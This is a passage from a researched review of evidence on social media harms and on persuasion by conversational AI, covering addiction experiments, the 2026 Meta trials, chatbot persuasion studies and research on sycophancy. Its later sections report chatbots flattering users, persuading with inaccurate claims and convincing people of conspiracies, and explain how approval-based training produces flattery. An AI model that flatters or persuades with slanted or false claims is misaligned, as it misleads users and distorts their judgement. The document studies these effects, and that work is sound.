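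In the first version of the paper, from 2023, users needed to be paid $59 on average to quit TikTok while others stayed on it, but would pay $28 for everyone, themselves included, to quit. The two answers are consistent because users who quit alone are left out of something the rest of the campus still uses.

| Situation | Value to the average TikTok user |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it | −$28 |
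| Everyone uses it except this student | −$87 |

The average student would need to be paid $59 to quit TikTok while others stayed. A standard measure of consumer benefit would count that as a gain from using TikTok, but it is a gain only compared with being the one person left out. For Instagram, the average student would need to be paid $47 to quit while others stayed, and would pay $10 to have everyone quit.

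Users differed a good deal around these averages. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a summary of the research, reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because of the platforms, so many others were not. Some students may also have been paying to spare their classmates from an app they disapprove of. College students probably face more pressure to keep up with their peers than retired people do.

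This kind of trap doesn't require a cognitive bias. A student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there has correctly judged what she would lose by leaving. That loss comes from her friends' use of the app, not from the order of the posts. Ranking could deepen the trap by keeping more of her friends on the app, but the experiment didn't vary the ranking. Some of the pressure to stay comes from the interface. Snapchat's Snapstreaks, for example, count the consecutive days on which two friends have sent each other pictures, and reset to zero if either misses a day.

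### Habit and self-control

In an American experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) recruited about 2,000 adults with Android phones. About 40% said they would like to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while another 42% didn't want to change it. To test whether people would act on what they said, the researchers recorded the time participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

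They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use more today than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. This economic definition is much broader than a clinical one would be, and psychiatry's main diagnostic manual doesn't list social media addiction as a disorder.

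To measure habit, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

To measure self-control, they gave another random group the option of setting daily time limits that would lock an app when reached. 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept those limits until the last weeks of the experiment. Average use across the whole group fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 to keep the lock for three weeks, though someone with perfect self-control would have no use for it.

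The researchers then used a model to estimate how much less people would use the apps if they had no self-control problems at all. The answer was 48 minutes a day, or 31% of their use. Habit accounts for the rise from 22 to 48, because each unwanted minute makes later minutes more tempting. In a much simplified version, if every minute of use adds 0.54 of a minute to later use, the 22 minutes grow to

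22 / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 48

The 31% therefore depends on how the model extends a three-month experiment into the long run, whereas the 22 minutes is a direct measurement.

The problem also varied widely. A later brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction* (2026), estimates that it added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief puts the national cost at about $20 billion a year, well below its range of $50 billion to more than $300 billion for the yearly benefit of an individual platform. By these figures, people can overuse Facebook and still gain from it, although the benefit estimates leave out the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe.

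The experiment also tested whether people are overconfident about their self-control. In Kleinberg's model of the impulsive and reflective user, such overconfidence can keep someone returning to an app that makes them worse off. Control participants underestimated how much they would use the apps in the next three weeks, but only by 6 minutes a day, or 4%. Most of the overuse in this experiment came from people who anticipated it. People may underestimate their use by more in ordinary life, because the researchers had reminded participants of their recent use just before they made their predictions.

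None of these numbers isolates the effect of ranking, because the apps were treated as a group and one of them was the web browser, which people also use for unrelated tasks such as booking appointments. Guess and colleagues' 2020 Facebook experiment gives a better idea of how much the algorithm adds to time spent. People with a chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than people with the ranked one. But nobody asked the people with the chronological feed whether they missed the ranked one or were glad to be rid of it.

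Allcott and colleagues say research needs to distinguish features people would choose in advance to turn off from features that are merely entertaining. A researcher could randomly assign people a ranked or chronological feed and offer everyone the same lockable time limits. If the ranked feed exploits weak self-control, people assigned that feed should set limits further below their actual use than people assigned the chronological one. Allcott and colleagues' data are from 2020, before short videos took over most feeds, and their participants were adults.

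### Small effects on average well-being

If social media did great harm to most users, people who gave it up should feel much better. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* reports a 2018 experiment in which researchers paid a random group of American adults to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. After the payments ended, they used Facebook about a fifth less than before the experiment. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, published in 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some users to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and compared them with others who left for only one week.

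| Change in use | Change in reported well-being |
|---|---|
| Four weeks off Facebook, 2018 | +0.09 SD |
| Payment to cut use, 56 fewer minutes a day, 2020 | +0.09 SD |
| Optional time limits, 22 fewer minutes a day, 2020 | +0.04 SD (not significant) |
| Five extra weeks off Facebook, 2020 | +0.06 SD |
| Five extra weeks off Instagram, 2020 | +0.04 SD |

An improvement of 0.09 of a standard deviation would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. In the payment experiment, this small improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

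Researchers who doubt that social media does much harm mainly cite effects of this size. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. They noted that eating potatoes had a similar link to well-being. Christopher Ferguson (2024) combined 27 experiments on reducing or altering social media use and could not distinguish the average effect from zero. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research didn't show that social media causes population-level changes in adolescent health.

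Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reply that the potato comparison combines boys with girls and television with Instagram. When they looked only at girls and social media, the link with poor mental health was clearly stronger, though it was still a correlation. The 2020 deactivation experiment offers some support for their view, because an exploratory analysis suggested that women under 25 accounted for most of the benefit of leaving Instagram.

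People also differ in whether they feel better or worse after browsing social media. Ine Beyens and colleagues (2020) questioned 63 Dutch adolescents repeatedly through the day and found that 46% tended to feel better after browsing passively, 10% felt worse and the rest felt no different. An average effect close to zero is therefore compatible with real harm to that 10%, but the sample is too small to show how common feeling worse is in other populations.

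Deactivation experiments may also understate what a whole school would gain by leaving social media. Each participant quits alone, so missing out offsets any relief from comparison. If the students in Bursztyn's experiment judged their own interests correctly, leaving together would have been worth $87 more to the average TikTok user than leaving alone. However, experiments that pay adults to leave Facebook could overstate the benefits if the volunteers were already tired of it.

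There is less evidence about ranking itself, and it gives critics less support. The five re-rankings tested over six months had no detectable effect on well-being, and hiding toxic posts made people lonelier. Neither experiment targeted the pictures of bodies and lifestyles that are thought to drive social comparison.

### The 2026 trials

On 24 March 2026, a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million against Meta after finding that it had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused. In August, a judge added $567 million and ordered the company to protect its youngest users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

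On 25 March a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The plaintiff, a young woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to the platforms as a child. Her lawsuit was the first of thousands like it to reach trial. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

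The largest case ended without a verdict. Dozens of states took Meta to trial in federal court in August before an advisory jury, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *The Meta social media trial*. Nine days after opening statements, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

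Jury selection in a second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, began on 28 October. The plaintiffs blamed features such as endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*. Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reported that Meta settled that week and Snap the following Monday, ending the trial before the jury heard any evidence.

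A settlement doesn't establish that a claim was true, since a company may pay to avoid the risk of losing. A verdict establishes more, but juries and researchers answer different questions. The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether it was more likely than not that negligent design had been a substantial cause of harm to one woman, K.G.M. It heard her history and the companies' documents, but it couldn't observe how she would have fared growing up without Instagram. The verdict could be right even if the average effect on young people is close to zero, because even a well-measured average doesn't show whether she was one of the people harmed.

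The jury also did not have to say which feature caused the harm. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers challenge the design as a whole, including endless scrolling, notifications and recommendations. The verdict would stand whether ranking had contributed most of the harm or hardly any.

The New Mexico finding is more direct evidence of what Meta knew, since courts can compel a company to hand over its records. But a company could conceal evidence of harm without having designed its feed to cause that harm.

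## Experiments on persuasion by conversational AI

A recommendation system selects existing content, whereas a chatbot composes new text for its user. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* explains that conversational systems compress many voices into one account and adapt it to the user. A chatbot can also answer an objection as soon as the user raises it.

Evidence about feeds therefore doesn't settle questions about chatbots, or the reverse. Nyhan's null result for like-minded Facebook posts, for example, is weak evidence about arguments composed for one reader. Chatbot results don't carry over to feeds because researchers pay people to hold these conversations, whereas someone scrolling may give a post two seconds. But a feed can show an argument to people who never asked for one, while a chatbot can persuade only those who agree to talk to it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion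 Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) calls this limit a fundamental difficulty for persuasion by AI.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with an opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the second ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

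GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message it had written in advance, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. Conversations contain more text as well as more interaction, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The table shows how much various changes to the chatbot added to its effect.

| Change | Extra shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
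|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the older one | +3.5 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | +2.3 |
| An instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | +0.4 |

The method in the third row is close to a recommendation system. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With this method, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

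Of eight strategies, instructing the chatbot to use facts was the most persuasive. Two techniques from political psychology, moral reframing and deep canvassing, were less effective than telling the chatbot to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

Accuracy fell, though. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy was 62% when instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Its conversations contained an average of 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate, across the whole study.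 A participant would therefore read about 15.5 accurate claims and 6.6 inaccurate ones, up from 4.7 and 0.9.

### Voters and professional persuaders

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), tested chatbots during election campaigns. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, support for the candidate the model argued for rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger among people who opposed that candidate and in conversations about policy instead of personality.

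A 3-point rise in support is a shift on a 100-point scale, and doesn't mean that 3% of voters changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 will almost certainly vote as before. Opinions moved by more than 10 points in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Most people had probably heard far less about that proposal than about Trump, so the chatbot could tell them more that was new. According to Nature Asia, participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more guarded than they would be with a chatbot they had consulted for advice.

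*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who could win up to £1,000. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3 and the models by about 13. After two four-hour sessions studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points.

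The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies that averaged 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished. This suggests that the AI won by supplying more material, not by bypassing people's judgement in some special way. But the length limit reduced reassurance, repetition and other content along with facts, so the test can't show that facts alone made the difference.

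In a further experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children.

### Personal data and tailored arguments

Concern about tailored persuasion predates chatbots. In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook advertisements matched to people's personalities, inferred from their likes, drew more clicks and purchases than mismatched ones. Dean Eckles and other critics objected that the researchers had not randomly assigned people to advertisements, because Facebook's software decides who in an audience sees each one. If an advertiser sends a lively advertisement and a quiet one to the same group of introverts, Facebook shows each to the people its software predicts will click on it. The quiet one could then do better because of its wording or because of who saw it.

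Chatbot experiments avoid this problem by assigning people at random. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

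The odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a person without it. This means GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding ties, because odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812 / 2.812.

The 81.2% increase combines the effect of facing an AI with the effect of personal data. GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9%, which could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the data appeared to raise GPT-4's odds by about 49%. The article originally called that increase statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (2026) corrects a calculation error and reports that the increase was not significant. The plausible range runs from a 2.9% fall to a 127.6% rise.

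GPT-4 also had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. If AI persuades mainly through the amount it can write, this limit would help explain why GPT-4 without personal data wasn't clearly more persuasive than people.

The other experiments also found little benefit from personal data. In the much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues, none of the three ways of using it added more than 1 point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for customised messages over a generic one, or for interactive messages. The result for interactive messages conflicts with Hackenburg's, though Hackenburg's sample was large enough to detect smaller differences.

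These chatbots used short questionnaires and statements of opinion. A platform that has recorded someone's viewing for ten years might have more useful information, such as which worries keep the person reading at night. None of the experiments tested such data.

### Persuasion through information or through bias

Facts persuaded people better than the psychological techniques did, which counts against the idea that chatbots succeed mainly by exploiting biases. In the most encouraging case, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had people tell a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. The chatbot then rebutted those reasons. People's belief in the theory fell, and the reduction lasted. Since these theories were false or had little support, persuasion made people more accurate. Follow-up work attributed the effect to the facts and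 evidence in the chatbot's replies, and found that the dialogues still reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human.

But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that the same method can also persuade people to believe conspiracies. The improvement in accuracy came from what the researchers told the chatbot to argue. The format of a fact-filled conversation doesn't ensure that the facts are true or fairly chosen.

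People also seem unable to tell true claims from false ones during a short conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was neither more persuasive nor significantly less persuasive, so readers didn't clearly discount the false claims. This may not reflect a cognitive bias, because people don't have time to check 25 claims in nine minutes.

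An advocate's selection of claims is lopsided even if every claim is true. A reader who treats it as a fair sample makes the same mistake as the people who learned about aliens from a personalised selection. Readers can avoid that mistake if they suspect a slant. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less successful at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Their suspicion made them harder to persuade, which in this case left them further from the view most economists hold.

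### Chatbots that agree with the user

People have less reason to suspect a chatbot that agrees with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics such as gun control, with 3,285 participants. Some talked to a chatbot told to validate their views, and others to one told to challenge them. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, a control group in the first experiment chatted about cats and dogs.

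Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. People thought the agreeable chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. One-sided facts produced most of the effect on certainty, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people were more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. A brief conversation can't have made them more intelligent, so their self-assessments became less accurate, unless they had been underrating themselves. This is better evidence of overconfidence than a change in their views on gun control, because questions about gun control have no correct answer.

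Those chatbots were following unusual instructions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that the standard models Rathje's group tested had no effect on political attitudes.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how much ordinary chatbots agree with people. They gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

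In one of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or condemned what they had done. Compared with the people it condemned, those it endorsed felt about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and 13% more willing to use the chatbot again. In another experiment, telling people that advice came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its influence on their judgement.

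It is hard to say how much of the difference between the groups came from flattery, because some of it may reflect people's response to being scolded. The instructions, which appear in an earlier version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), told the second chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval.

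*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Participants either discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one. Compared with the neutral group, however, they were not significantly more certain and did not rate themselves significantly more favourably against the average person. This is the longest of these trials, and its results weaken the claim that ordinary flattery inflates confidence.

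However, it did find that people with the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one, by 0.20 standard deviations, although they spent no less time with others. The researchers attribute this to comparison, because the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did.

### Flattery and better decisions

Chatbot advice can improve decisions even when it favors the user's existing view. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people work on economic tasks such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Even so, the advice narrowed the gap between the decisions of people with opposite leanings by 0.22 of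 a standard deviation, although 82% of the 249 researchers surveyed had predicted that the gap would widen. On tasks with correct answers, accuracy improved by 0.12 of a standard deviation.

When the researchers made the chatbot much more flattering, it narrowed the gap less, but the gap was still no wider than among people who had no chatbot. They suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose a woman thinks a chatbot adds 20 points out of 100 to its rating of any plan. If it gives hers 80, she treats that as 60. If the developer then raises the flattery to 40 points without her noticing, the same plan gets 100 and she treats that as 80. On this account, flattery misleads people when there is more of it than they expect.

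People also became more confident that they had made the best decision. Where their accuracy also improved, some of the added confidence was justified, but the reported figures can't show whether confidence and accuracy rose by matching amounts.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show how agreement can mislead even someone who reasons well. They consider a chatbot that chooses examples to fit the user's current guess. Suppose a man is trying to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers. He thinks two rules are equally likely: the numbers must rise by two each time, or they need only rise. The second rule is correct. If one in ten rising sequences goes up in twos, each such example is ten times as likely under the first rule as under the second. After two of them, he should be 99% sure of the first rule if the examples are a random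 sample. But the chatbot picked them to match his guess, so they give him no evidence about which rule is right.

In their experiment on a similar task, people using a standard GPT model grew more confident by 0.24 standard deviations between the first and third rounds. Practice may explain part of that rise.

### Why training on approval produces flattery

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts those choices:

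chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty of strength β keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies the odds of giving answer A instead of B by

e^((r_A − r_B)/β)

Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a frank one 60% of the time, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the chatbot gave the two equally often before training on these choices and β is 0.2, the new odds are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1, so the chatbot now flatters 88% of the time. A feed that ranks by engagement can similarly turn a small difference in clicks into a large difference in exposure.

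Earlier research supports this explanation. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) reports that researchers have traced flattery at least partly to preference data that reward agreeable answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said its changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. It later reported that, in its own tests, GPT-5 flattered users less than GPT-4o did.

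Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery over time. The test covered only each model's first reply, so it would miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation.

The evidence on what users want is mixed. Participants in the same study found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots on personal problems, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. People may want flattery more about personal problems than about investments, and they may like it in moderation but not in excess. Those who chose the flattering chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely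 to say it gave the most objective advice. Training based only on which chatbot people chose would not distinguish between these reasons.
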